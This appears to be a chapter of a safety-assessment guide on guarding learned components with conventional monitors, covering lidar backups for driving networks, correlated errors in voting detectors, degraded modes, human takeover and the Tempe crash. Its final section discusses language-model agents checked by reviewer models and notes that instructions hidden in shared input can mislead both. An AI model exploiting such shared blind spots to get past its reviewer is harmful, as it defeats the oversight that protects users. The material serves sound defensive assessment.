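An incomplete mission often means only a late delivery, but in some systems, reaching a safe state requires a resource that the learned component can waste. For example, each command may keep a drone well clear of buildings while taking it further from its only landing site. The recoverable region then has to account for battery charge and distance to the landing site. Otherwise, the monitor will keep approving commands until the drone can no longer land safely.

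### When a network supplies the state

All these monitors require the state of the system as input. The pendulum's state came from angle sensors and the rover's from a lidar, and neither required a neural network. On a public road, a neural network often estimates the distance to the next obstacle. If the estimate is 2 metres too long, the braking monitor switches too late, and the car can hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second even though the arithmetic, the brakes and the switch all work perfectly.

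Engineers can add a margin for measurement error if they know how large the error can be. They can sometimes determine this for a perception network that uses camera images, at least statistically and for conditions like those in the test data. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They want the perception network to output its uncertainty with each result, and to report "unknown" when its operating assumptions no longer hold, so that later components do not use unreliable results as if they were certain.

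If the perception network misses an obstacle altogether, no safety margin helps, because the monitor calculates as if the road were empty. The monitor also cannot rely on the network to report "unknown", since networks can be confidently wrong. A perception error like this defeats both the learned controller and its monitor, so the perception network is rated essential even if the controller is rated only important. To lower the network's rating, designers need to give the monitor an independent source of distance measurements, such as a lidar with simple rules. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the Simplex architecture to perception for this reason.

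## Backing up learned perception

The braking monitor can use the laws of motion to calculate where a command will take the car, without relying on the network. Those laws aren't enough to determine whether a person is standing in the road. The camera image has no label to check the network's answer against, and the network may be the only part of the car that can interpret the image.

Designers usually give the backup an easier task than the network's, because a conventional program that could check all its answers would make the network unnecessary. The yard vehicle's scanner, for example, only has to detect that something is there.

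### Why the backup does not have to name the object

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) begins with four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three of them, the system did not detect a lorry, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, in Arizona in 2018, the software lost track of a pedestrian as the label it gave her kept changing. Detecting that something solid was ahead would have been enough to prevent each collision, even without a correct label.

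They support this with a short mathematical argument. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without entering the space occupied by any obstacle. Staying out of each of these spaces is the same as staying out of the one region they cover together. To avoid a collision, the car therefore only has to know the extent of that region, not what the obstacles are or where one ends and the next begins.

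The backup can also ignore other details. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The backup doesn't need to detect a vehicle hidden behind a wall, because the car has to avoid the wall anyway. If the backup underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily, but an overestimate may make it brake too late, so engineers need a strict limit only on overestimates.

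The simpler question leaves out information that helps predict movement. A bollard and a child at the kerb both count as obstacles, although only the child might step into the road.

### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea, in which a simple part guards a complex one, to obstacle detection. Its "mission layer" is the complete learned driving system, and its "safety layer" is a conventional program that finds obstacles with a lidar. The safety layer checks whether the mission layer's network has reported something in the same place as each obstacle. If not, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if they could. It also limits the car's speed.

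The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams at fixed angles. On a flat road, the points where successive beams land form a level line. When a beam hits an upright object, the line from the previous point climbs steeply, and the program counts anything steeper than 10 degrees as an obstacle. Because the beams spread apart with distance, a low object far away can fit between two of them. Bansal and colleagues proved how tall an obstacle at distance x must be for the program to find it, and simplified the result to a straight line:

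height ≥ a × x + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. No comparable rule exists for a neural network that looks for pedestrians. For the lidar they studied, the minimum height stayed below half a metre everywhere within 75 metres. That covers a standing adult, but perhaps not a person lying on the ground far ahead.

The rule determines how fast the car may go. In the simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the proof guaranteed detection of a car's rear end, 0.75 metres high, only within about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the stopping formula used earlier for the yard vehicle gives a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This calculation allows 0.01 seconds for computing, but the slowest measured times for the safety layer's two programs total 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

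Bad weather matters much more. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze the range would be 10 metres, and the same formula gives a speed limit of about 12 metres per second. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, but the lidar was mounted 2.3 metres above the road, so its beams would not reach the ground and the guarantee would no longer apply. Some other dependable device has to detect the haze or fog and lower the speed limit.

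Bansal and colleagues tested the detection program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted separately in each frame. The researchers removed 5,194 that were too close for the roof lidar's lowest beam to reach the ground in front of them, and then those that posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possible misses. The researchers inspected each one and found no real misses, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into two boxes.

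This result is encouraging, but the 7,565 detections are much weaker evidence than they seem because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. The test also leaves out obstacles very close to the car. Bansal and colleagues suggest covering that area with additional low-mounted lidars.

They then ran 2,400 simulations with Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software as the mission layer. A car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from one of ten distances. In a third of the runs, the experimenters removed the stationary vehicle from the network's output. Below 17.71 metres per second, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked fully from the start. From some starting points the car crashed either way, because brakes of this strength cannot stop a car travelling at 15 metres per second within 10 metres. Above 17.71 metres per second, the car with the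 missing detection crashed more often than the car that braked at once.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian walking towards the car. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and in principle a filter could discard a real obstacle. The safety layer reacts only to obstacles that the network has missed. If the network detects a deer and the planner drives into it, the safety layer does nothing, because swerving into another vehicle might be worse and the layer is not able to compare the two outcomes.

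An assessor could therefore rate the network "important" for detecting stationary obstacles that are tall enough, in clear air and below the speed limit. The network may still be essential for detecting a person who walks into the car's path.

### Letting the safety layer use the network's output

A program that only detects solid objects tends to brake for harmless ones, such as a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, tries to reduce this braking by letting the two layers exchange information.

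The safety layer can send the position of a missed obstacle to the planner to trigger a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes a verified check, and brakes otherwise. This exchange adds little risk because the conventional side still controls whether the car follows the new plan.

In the other direction, the network sends lane positions to the safety layer. The car then brakes for an unreported obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. This lets a learned output influence the protection, which safety engineers normally forbid.

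The paper restricts what the safety layer may use as input. The layer must not use anything that the network's obstacle detection relies on, such as a program that cleans up the sensor data, because a single fault there could make both fail. It must not use the planner's output either, since that would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover. It may use lane positions, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection takes the other's result as input. The paper proves that, within the limits of Perception Simplex, a missed obstacle alone still can't cause a collision if the lane positions are correct.

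Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time without a safety layer, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. By the paper's formulas, the risk when both errors occur is 10% with Perception Simplex, about 50% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no safety layer. The paper calls the additional risk marginal, but that is true only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer.

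The paper defends its reliance on correct lane detection by comparing it with reliance on working brakes. Every Simplex design assumes that the brakes work, and a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous. However, engineers don't know how to show that a learned lane detector is reliable, as they do for brakes.

The test for independence is also too weak for a dependence rating. It checks only whether one function feeds the other, so two functions can pass even if they share a camera or belong to the same network. In the paper's test car, one network, TransFuser++, supplied both the lanes and the obstacle detections. An assessor who treats that network as a single component has to assume its worst output, in which it misses the obstacle and places the lane boundary so that the obstacle appears outside the car's lane. The safety layer might then only release the throttle, so the network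 is essential.

The experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, with one stationary obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. The experimenters imitated a missed detection by replaying commands the network had produced on an empty road. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
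|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven, an increase unlikely to be due to chance even with so few runs. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds with the network alone. In a separate simulator, the car that could request a new route from its planner completed 29 of 39 drives with an obstacle in its lane. The experimenters have not tried both kinds of exchange in one car.

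They also assumed that the lane information was correct in every run. The results therefore show how much service this information restores, but not what happens when it is wrong, which is the new risk in this design.

### A checker with its own sensor

TransFuser++ and the safety layer used data from the same lidar, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both. The paper excludes this case by assuming that no sensor fails. The yard vehicle is better protected against such a fault because its scanner and detector use separate sensors.

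A separate sensor helps most if it fails under different conditions. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness that defeats a camera need not affect it. It also measures long distances more accurately than a pair of stereo cameras. Bansal and colleagues note that a lidar's error grows in proportion to distance, while a stereo pair's error grows with the square of distance. If both were wrong by 10 centimetres at 10 metres, the lidar would be wrong by 40 centimetres at 40 metres and the stereo pair by 160 centimetres. A lidar's weaknesses include very reflective, very dark and transparent surfaces, so an assessor in the freight yard should look for glass doors and polished metal panels as well as fog.

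Sending both sensors' data to one network can make the network more accurate, but it doesn't provide a backup for when the network is wrong. Nobody can verify how the network combines the data, and it may give too little weight to the sensor that is right. To serve as a backup, the second sensor needs a path to the brakes that bypasses the network.

When two separate systems disagree, the vehicle usually can't determine which is right. The cautious rule is to stop if either reports an obstacle, but each system adds its own false alarms, and a third or fourth sensor eventually makes the vehicle too slow to be useful.

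### Voting among several networks

Another approach is to run several networks and combine their outputs. It needs no conventional algorithm and can sometimes use the existing camera, but its value depends on how often the networks make the same mistake.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three common voting rules. The system can accept an object if any network reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. The first rule misses the fewest people but passes on every false alarm. The last removes most false alarms but misses a person whenever any one network does.

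Designers can measure the limits of voting between networks before choosing a voting rule. The best possible result is the share of objects that at least one network gets right, and the worst is the share that all of them get right. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 people in 1,000, and 12 of them are missed by both. Accepting a report from either detector finds 988 people, and requiring both finds 972. No voting rule can find the 12 people that neither detector reports. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would miss the same person less than once per 1,000 people on average.

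Nagao and Machida's measure includes false alarms as well as misses. It is calculated by finding the share of errors in each image and then averaging those shares over all images. One missed person therefore adds less to the average in a crowded street than in a nearly empty yard, although the danger to that person is the same. An assessor should also count the people whom every network misses.

An early experiment shows how quickly shared errors can limit the benefit of redundancy. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, had pairs of small networks classify 10,000 handwritten digits. The networks were either convolutional, which look for small local patterns, or fully connected, which are simpler. A pair gave an answer only if both networks agreed.

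| Pair | Each network alone: wrong | Both agree on a wrong digit | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional | 0.39–0.49% | 0.21–0.25% | 0.30–0.46% |
| Two fully connected | 1.51–1.60% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| One of each | 0.39–1.60% | 0.17–0.25% | 1.44–1.58% |

Requiring two convolutional networks to agree only roughly halved the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.002% of the digits, but the actual rate was more than a hundred times higher. Pairing a convolutional network with a fully connected one worked just as well, even though the fully connected network made three to four times as many mistakes, because its mistakes differed more from the convolutional network's. Both networks in these mixed pairs were wrong about thirty times as often as independence would predict. The mixed pairs also disagreed more often, which in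 a vehicle would mean more stops.

Doran and Reif also added two networks' scores and took the highest total. This always produced an answer, but 0.34–0.37% of the answers were wrong. Adding scores is more accurate than using either network alone, but requiring agreement is safer if the system can stop when the networks disagree. Training two identical networks on separate halves of the data and adding their scores gave no improvement over one network trained on all the data.

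Running a network on altered copies of an image was more promising. One network had misread 11 images of the digit 8, and it read 10 of them correctly after they were rotated by about 340 degrees. However, the experimenters knew the right answer, and a vehicle would have no way to determine which rotation gave the correct reading.

These were tiny networks on an easy task, and newer measurements use more varied models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by employees of the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, compared models' errors on small photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes. The errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Each model was trained on only 2,000 pictures, and the researchers did not try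 to make the models accurate, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly road detectors' errors would be correlated. The researchers also warn that models from different companies can share errors if they use the same public dataset or adapt the same large pretrained model. A buyer who orders a second detector from another supplier should therefore ask what each detector was built from.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compared 17 larger models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within the same family and 0.53 across families. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship between their errors, and 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same questions. By the paper's calculation, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

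These models don't drive cars, and the correlation could be lower or higher for rare misses by a pedestrian detector. The figure still shows what is at stake. For two detectors that each miss a share p of people, with an error correlation of ρ, the earlier covariance formula becomes

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each detector misses one person in 1,000 (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.53, both detectors miss about one person in 1,900. Adding the second detector roughly halves the number of misses, whereas adding an independent one would reduce it a thousandfold.

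Voting among networks can therefore improve a perception system without changing its rating. If the networks are the only protection, an assessor has no grounds for assuming that they fail independently, so the group as a whole is still rated essential.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor could watch for unfamiliar images and switch to the fallback when one appears. Adelard concludes in its report for the UK nuclear regulator that operators should not rely heavily on such monitors at present.

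Software can easily check whether a temperature is within limits, but operating conditions for images are hard to turn into a test. A rule that allows a detector to operate only "in good light" applies to the whole scene, including shadows and glare, and Adelard says that checking an image against such a rule may be infeasible with current technology.

Even a precise description of the operating conditions would not show where the network works well. That depends partly on its training data, which may include thousands of sunny mornings and only a few wet evenings. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images has to learn from the same data, so assuring it raises many of the same problems as assuring the network. All the monitoring methods also assume that the data in service have the same distribution as the training data, which is a problem because the monitor is supposed to detect when the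 data have changed. Some methods may also make the network less accurate.

A network's own confidence value also lacks independence, whether engineers train the network to produce it, derive it from the strength of the output signal, or check whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Doran and Reif tried a simple version with their digit readers, accepting an answer only if it scored well above the second-best one. This removed few of the wrong answers and left more digits undecided.

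A network can fail on familiar inputs, so even a monitor that caught every unfamiliar one would not be enough. Adelard notes that good performance isn't guaranteed even within the region where the supplier has tested the network. The yard vehicle's detector could miss a person in an ordinary coat on an ordinary morning, and if the monitor found nothing unusual in the image, the vehicle would drive on.

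Adelard recommends making the network itself more robust to unfamiliar inputs and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when the network gets one wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can still be useful as an extra trigger for slowing down, as long as the assessor gives it no credit in the rating.

A vehicle can check some limits on its operating conditions without interpreting an image. Adelard's examples include geofencing, which uses satellite positioning or a similar system to keep a vehicle within a permitted area. The freight yard's operator could geofence the vehicle to the routes where engineers collected the training images. This would prevent failures caused by unfamiliar places, but the vehicle would still need its scanner because it could meet unfamiliar people or loads on those routes.

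## Degraded modes and handover to people

The backups described so far mostly stop the vehicle, which is right when the system has missed a pedestrian but needlessly drastic when it has lost a radio link. Engineers can instead plan a series of degraded modes, each providing less service and relying on less equipment than the one before. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on driverless cars, concludes from earlier studies that "working" and "not working" are too few categories, because a car can keep driving with reduced ability after some faults but can only bring itself to a stop after others.

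### Designing the modes

The engineers first group the system's functions by the inputs and equipment they need. In the yard vehicle, gentle braking for people needs the camera, the detector and the computer. Following the route needs the vehicle's position and the same computer. The emergency stop needs only the scanner, its wiring and the brakes. Receiving new orders needs the radio. If the computer fails, the vehicle loses both gentle braking and route-following but keeps its emergency stop.

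For each loss, the engineers then choose the best service that is still safe and set conditions for entering and leaving that degraded mode. The table shows these choices and conditions for a yard vehicle whose trailers have skirts, so that nobody can walk into the wheels.

| What has failed | What the vehicle does | It enters this mode when | It returns to normal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs its route at up to 3.7 m/s | It passes a self-test at standstill | (Already normal) |
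| Radio | Finishes the trip, then parks | No message arrives for 5 seconds | It has parked and the link has worked for a minute |
| Detector | Finishes the trip at up to 1.6 m/s, then parks | No new output arrives for 0.3 seconds | A technician has repaired and tested it |
| Position or shared computer | Stops | The position jumps, or the computer falls silent | A technician has repaired and tested it |
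| Scanner | Stops | The scanner fails a self-test or falls silent | A technician has repaired and tested it |

The limit of 1.6 metres per second was calculated earlier for a person walking towards the vehicle on wet ground. If several things fail at once, the vehicle uses the most restrictive mode that applies, so the engineers don't need to design a separate mode for every combination.

The vehicle could still drive without its scanner, but the detector would then be essential.

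A degraded mode helps only when something has detected the failure. If the detector reports an empty yard while a person is walking towards the vehicle, the vehicle stays in normal mode at 3.7 metres per second, too fast for the scanner to protect that person. The detector is still essential for protecting against this hazard, however well the engineers have designed the other modes.

When computing power runs short, the system can stop less important programs to keep more important ones running, as *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes. In the yard, the system would first stop the network that counts pedestrians for traffic statistics.

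Designers also have to decide whether to restrict the vehicle after a fault or from the start. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares the two approaches. In earlier work by Colwell and colleagues, a faulty vehicle keeps driving within a smaller range of conditions and may still finish its job. Under the 2026 paper's approach, which is for vehicles driven remotely by a person, the vehicle may only enter conditions where its degraded mode could bring it to a safe stop. This permanent restriction reduces service somewhat every day, but it keeps the vehicle out of conditions its fallback cannot handle.

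### Checking the transitions

Switching between two safe modes can itself be unsafe. Suppose the detector fails while the vehicle is moving at 3.7 metres per second on dry ground and somebody is walking towards it. The scanner can protect that person only when the vehicle is moving slower than about 2.5 metres per second. If the vehicle slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the person has no dependable protection for about a second. The engineers can shorten this period by making the vehicle brake harder, or remove it by lowering the normal speed limit.

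*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) checks the transitions of a much more complicated system. The car has a main driving channel, a simpler safety channel with its own sensors and network, and an emergency channel that can only brake.

| Mode | What has failed | What the car does | Possible next modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | Drives normally | Detour, Comfort Stop, Safe Stop |
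| Detour | The safety channel | Drives in full comfort to the nearest repair shop | Emergency Stop |
| Comfort Stop | Part of the main channel, or the car is leaving its operating conditions | Pulls over gently, using the safety channel | Safe Stop, Emergency Stop |
| Safe Stop | The main controller's monitor, or the main network | Pulls over quickly or stops in its lane | None |
| Emergency Stop | Parts of both channels | Brakes as hard as it can, without using sensors | None |

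In Safe Stop, the safety channel cuts the power to the main controller before taking over. Otherwise a faulty controller could keep sending commands to the brakes and steering.

Fu and colleagues used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. One of the five requirements was that exactly one healthy component always controls the car. An early version passed when each network could store one or two messages. When each could store three, the program found a deadlock after running for more than ten days and exploring 215 million states. The safety channel had filled the main network with reports about a faulty sensor and then failed. The main controller detected the failure and tried to start Detour, but the network was too full to accept its command. Nobody is likely to find such a sequence on a test drive. The engineers added the missing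 transitions, and the final version met all five requirements in a model with over a billion states.

The proof covers little beyond the switching logic. The model assumes that the car always detects faults, that every switch is instantaneous and never fails, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. It also treats the car as safe as soon as it enters Safe Stop or Emergency Stop, although a car braking blindly on a motorway may not be safe.

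An assessor should rate the learned component separately in each mode. In Nominal mode, the car can catch some perception errors by comparing its two channels. In Detour mode, the safety channel has failed, so the car drives to the repair shop at full service without that comparison. A network that is important but not essential in Nominal mode may therefore be essential in Detour mode.

### Fallback models for an online service

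Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, designed degraded modes for software in which a mistake costs money. They work for Trustly, which handles payments made directly from bank accounts. A learned model estimates the risk of fraud in each payment, largely from data that the customer's bank supplies. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

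- The bank's data do not arrive.
- The data arrive but are corrupted.
- The model is unavailable.
- The model answers most requests normally but takes too long over a few.

The service tries its fallbacks in a fixed order. If a group of inputs is missing, it switches to a model trained without that group. If a model does not respond, the service may try again, depending on the payment, the chance of a second failure and the time left. As a last resort, it uses a small model with few inputs. This model is built into the main payment software and works even when every other model is down.

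If the customer's system waits 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts can leave no time for a fallback. The service can avoid this by running a fallback model alongside the main one, so that a score is ready if the main model is late. Because this repeats much of the computing, Polleti and colleagues suggest doing it only for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

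With three groups of inputs, there are six possible fallback models, three that use two groups and three that use one. For N groups, the number is 2^N − 2. Polleti and colleagues give it as N factorial, which is also 6 for three groups but far too high for more. For ten groups, N factorial is about 3.6 million, while the correct number is 1,022. Even 1,022 models are too many to maintain, and the paper advises keeping only a few. If a model using group C alone does as well as one using B and C, the company needs only the first.

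They compared the models by a standard score that combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. The worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model, and the built-in model scored about 58% below it. Fewer than one payment in ten million reached the built-in model.

These are the company's own figures from one product, and the paper does not report a controlled comparison or fraud losses during outages. The average may also understate the risk, because the payments that reach the weakest model probably come close together in time, and a fraudster who notices an outage has good reason to attack then.

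The design handles missing and late answers well, but no fallback starts if the main model gives a fraudulent payment a plausible low score. The fallbacks keep the service running but do not reduce its dependence on the main model being right.

### Why leaving out an input can be more predictable

A developer could instead train one model to tolerate missing inputs. Polleti and colleagues prefer separate models because nobody can predict how far a tolerant model's performance will drop in a given failure.

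Suppose two groups of inputs, A and B, each produce a warning score from 0 to 10 and usually agree. The main model calculates 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B and blocks any payment that scores above 5. A fraudulent payment that scores 10 on both gets a total of 10. If A fails and arrives as 0, the total is 3 and the payment goes through. A model trained on B alone gives B its full weight, so it still scores the payment at 10 and blocks it.

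The model that doesn't use input A gives the same answer whatever A contains, so a developer can measure its accuracy in advance and expect the same accuracy when A fails. The developer could instead train the main model to treat 0 as "missing", but the next failure might deliver yesterday's value or half the right one, and nobody can test every possibility.

This works only if payments during the outage resemble those in the test and something has detected that A is wrong. A missing input is easy to detect, but a slightly corrupted one may not be. A tolerant model is better in that case because it needs no switch and may still work despite small undetected errors.

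### How long people take

When no model or simple controller can take over, designers often give the job to a person. The assessor should examine this fallback as critically as any other, because people need time to react, see only part of the situation and lose skills they do not use.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers tend to take longer when absorbed in another task, and results from simulators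 can differ greatly from those in real cars.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety argument because a minority of drivers take much longer. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.3. About one driver in 37 would still not have taken over after 7 seconds, a warning time researchers often use. The person's coverage would then be at most about 97%, before counting drivers who respond in time but do the wrong thing.

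A driver also needs time to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues divide the time a car should allow into the expected takeover time and a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested totals ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with an average buffer of 6 seconds. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so more time is not always better.

In road tests of two production cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that takeover requests came about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver relying on the request could not have responded in time.

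### The death in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a person in the driver's seat as its fallback. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
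| 5.6 | The system first detected the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

By the time the system recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the operator had to respond. Even an average driver in the studies above would have needed more than twice the remaining 1.2 seconds to do so.

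The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She would have had to see the pedestrian herself and act without waiting for the system.

Uber had made this less likely. It had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars, which left the remaining one with more to do, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures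 against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Restoring Volvo's braking matters most for a dependence rating because the braking does not rely on anyone paying attention.

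### Deciding when to ask a person

A system that sorts documents or payments can wait for an answer, so it can pass doubtful cases to a person before acting. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for choosing those cases.

For each image of a handwritten digit, a network outputs ten numbers that add up to 1, one for each possible digit. To get a typical output for a 4, for example, the researchers average the outputs for all the training images of a 4 that the network read correctly. They then measure how far the outputs for misread images are from the typical output, and use the smallest distance as the threshold. The system accepts an answer if its output is closer than the threshold and sends the rest to a person.

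Only 4 of the 9,838 correct answers in the digit test (0.04%) fell outside the threshold. The share was the same for a larger network that recognised photographs of objects. People would therefore spend very little time checking answers that were already right.

The evidence that the rule catches wrong answers is much weaker. Sikar and colleagues expect every accepted answer to be correct, but for the digits 3, 4 and 9, at least one wrong answer in the test lay inside the threshold. A more basic problem is that the test seems to measure distance from the typical output for the correct digit, which nobody knows when the system is in use. Many of the wrong answers lie more than 1 unit from the typical output, and some lie 1.4 units away. An answer cannot lie that far from the typical output for the digit the network chose. If the network is 99% sure that a 4 is a 9, its output is far from a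 typical 4 but very close to a typical 9, so the system would accept it.

A fair test would measure distances to the network's own answer and count the wrong answers the system accepts. Even if the system accepted about 9,800 answers without an error, the 3/n rule would justify claiming only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300.

A stricter threshold catches more errors but gives people more work. If the researchers had used a threshold one-tenth as large, the system would have sent 16% of the 8s to a person. The rule would not help the yard vehicle's detector, because the detector produces ten outputs a second and nobody could judge the doubtful ones in time.

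### When a human fallback earns credit

The best argument for a human fallback is that people can deal with situations the designers did not foresee. Uber's system never recognized that a woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road, but a person looking through the windscreen probably would have. People can also find information outside the system, for example by phoning a colleague.

The system hands over to people rarely, and often late. Without its scanner, the yard vehicle has a dangerous miss about once in 500 hours, so a supervisor who works eight-hour shifts would see one about every 62 shifts. If engineers make the detector ten times better, the supervisor waits more than two years for each one. A better detector can therefore leave the supervisor less vigilant and less practised when a miss comes. Adelard adds that operators need to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand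 or with conventional tools. An operator who has never done the job without the AI is a weak fallback from the start.

An assessor can give a person credit as independent protection if all of these hold:

- The person can detect the problem without relying on the learned component, for example from a separate gauge.
- Even a slow responder has enough time to notice, decide and finish the action.
- The person can do the task and practises it regularly.
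- The person is present and free to act, even when several systems need help at once.
- The person's action leads to a safe state.

An operator with a separate thermometer and 15 minutes to cool a tank can meet these conditions, so the AI controlling the tank may be rated important. The yard vehicle's supervisor can't meet them because there are only seconds to respond.

The assessor should also ask what happens if the person does nothing. A distracted person causes only a delay if the system waits for approval and waiting is safe, but provides no protection if the system carries on unless somebody objects.

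The system's operator can run unannounced drills to support a coverage claim. By the 3/n rule, 30 drills without a failure support a claim that the person fails less than 10% of the time, and 300 support a claim of less than 1%. Many companies could manage 30, but running 300 would mean drilling often enough to keep the person unusually alert, so the result might not hold after the drills ended.

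In the freight yard, people are more useful after the vehicle has stopped. The scanner and brakes can prevent the collision. While the brakes hold the vehicle, somebody can walk over, look under the trailers and take as long as necessary to decide whether it may move again.

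## General-purpose models and agents guarded by other models

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which does one task and produces one kind of output, it can answer questions, write programs and plan work. When a developer connects it to tools such as a command line or a payment system, it becomes an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. As with the detector, the assessor assumes the worst output, which for an agent is the most harmful action its tools allow, and asks what would prevent the harm.

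Developers often guard a language-model agent with a second language model that reviews what the agent proposes. This reviewer can prevent many accidents, but it counts as independent protection only if it does not fail in the same cases as the agent.

### Which protections are learned

| Protection | Learned? | A typical way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals: the model turns down dangerous requests | Yes | An unusual wording gets an answer |
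| Classifier: a network that labels inputs or outputs as dangerous | Yes | It labels a dangerous output as harmless |
| Model-based reviewer: a second model that approves or rejects actions | Yes | It accepts the agent's mistaken explanation |
| Permissions | No | Somebody grants the agent more than it needs |
| Network isolation | No | The isolation has a flaw |
| Spending limit | No | It caps each purchase but not the total |
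| Reversible transactions | No | Nobody has tested the undo function |
| Human approval | No | The approver stops reading the requests |

Trained refusals are not even a separate layer, because they belong to the same network whose failure the assessor is considering.

For each hazard, the assessor asks whether the system would stay safe if every learned part failed at the same time in the worst possible way. If it would not, the learned parts are essential as a group. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the assessor takes no "credit" for learned parts in this test. Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for guards that contain machine learning, provided that simpler guards back them up and the last ones are conventionally engineered.

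It is reasonable to assume that all the learned parts fail together, because they often read the same text. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a proposal for reviewing agents' changes to computer systems, He and Yu (2026) warn that an attacker can hide instructions in the material a reviewing model has to read. If the agent has read the same material, one planted sentence could mislead both.

A fixed limit can be enough by itself. If an agent that buys computing time can spend at most $500 a day, it can't waste more than that, whatever the cause. A limit of $50 per purchase doesn't cap the total, because the agent could make a thousand purchases.

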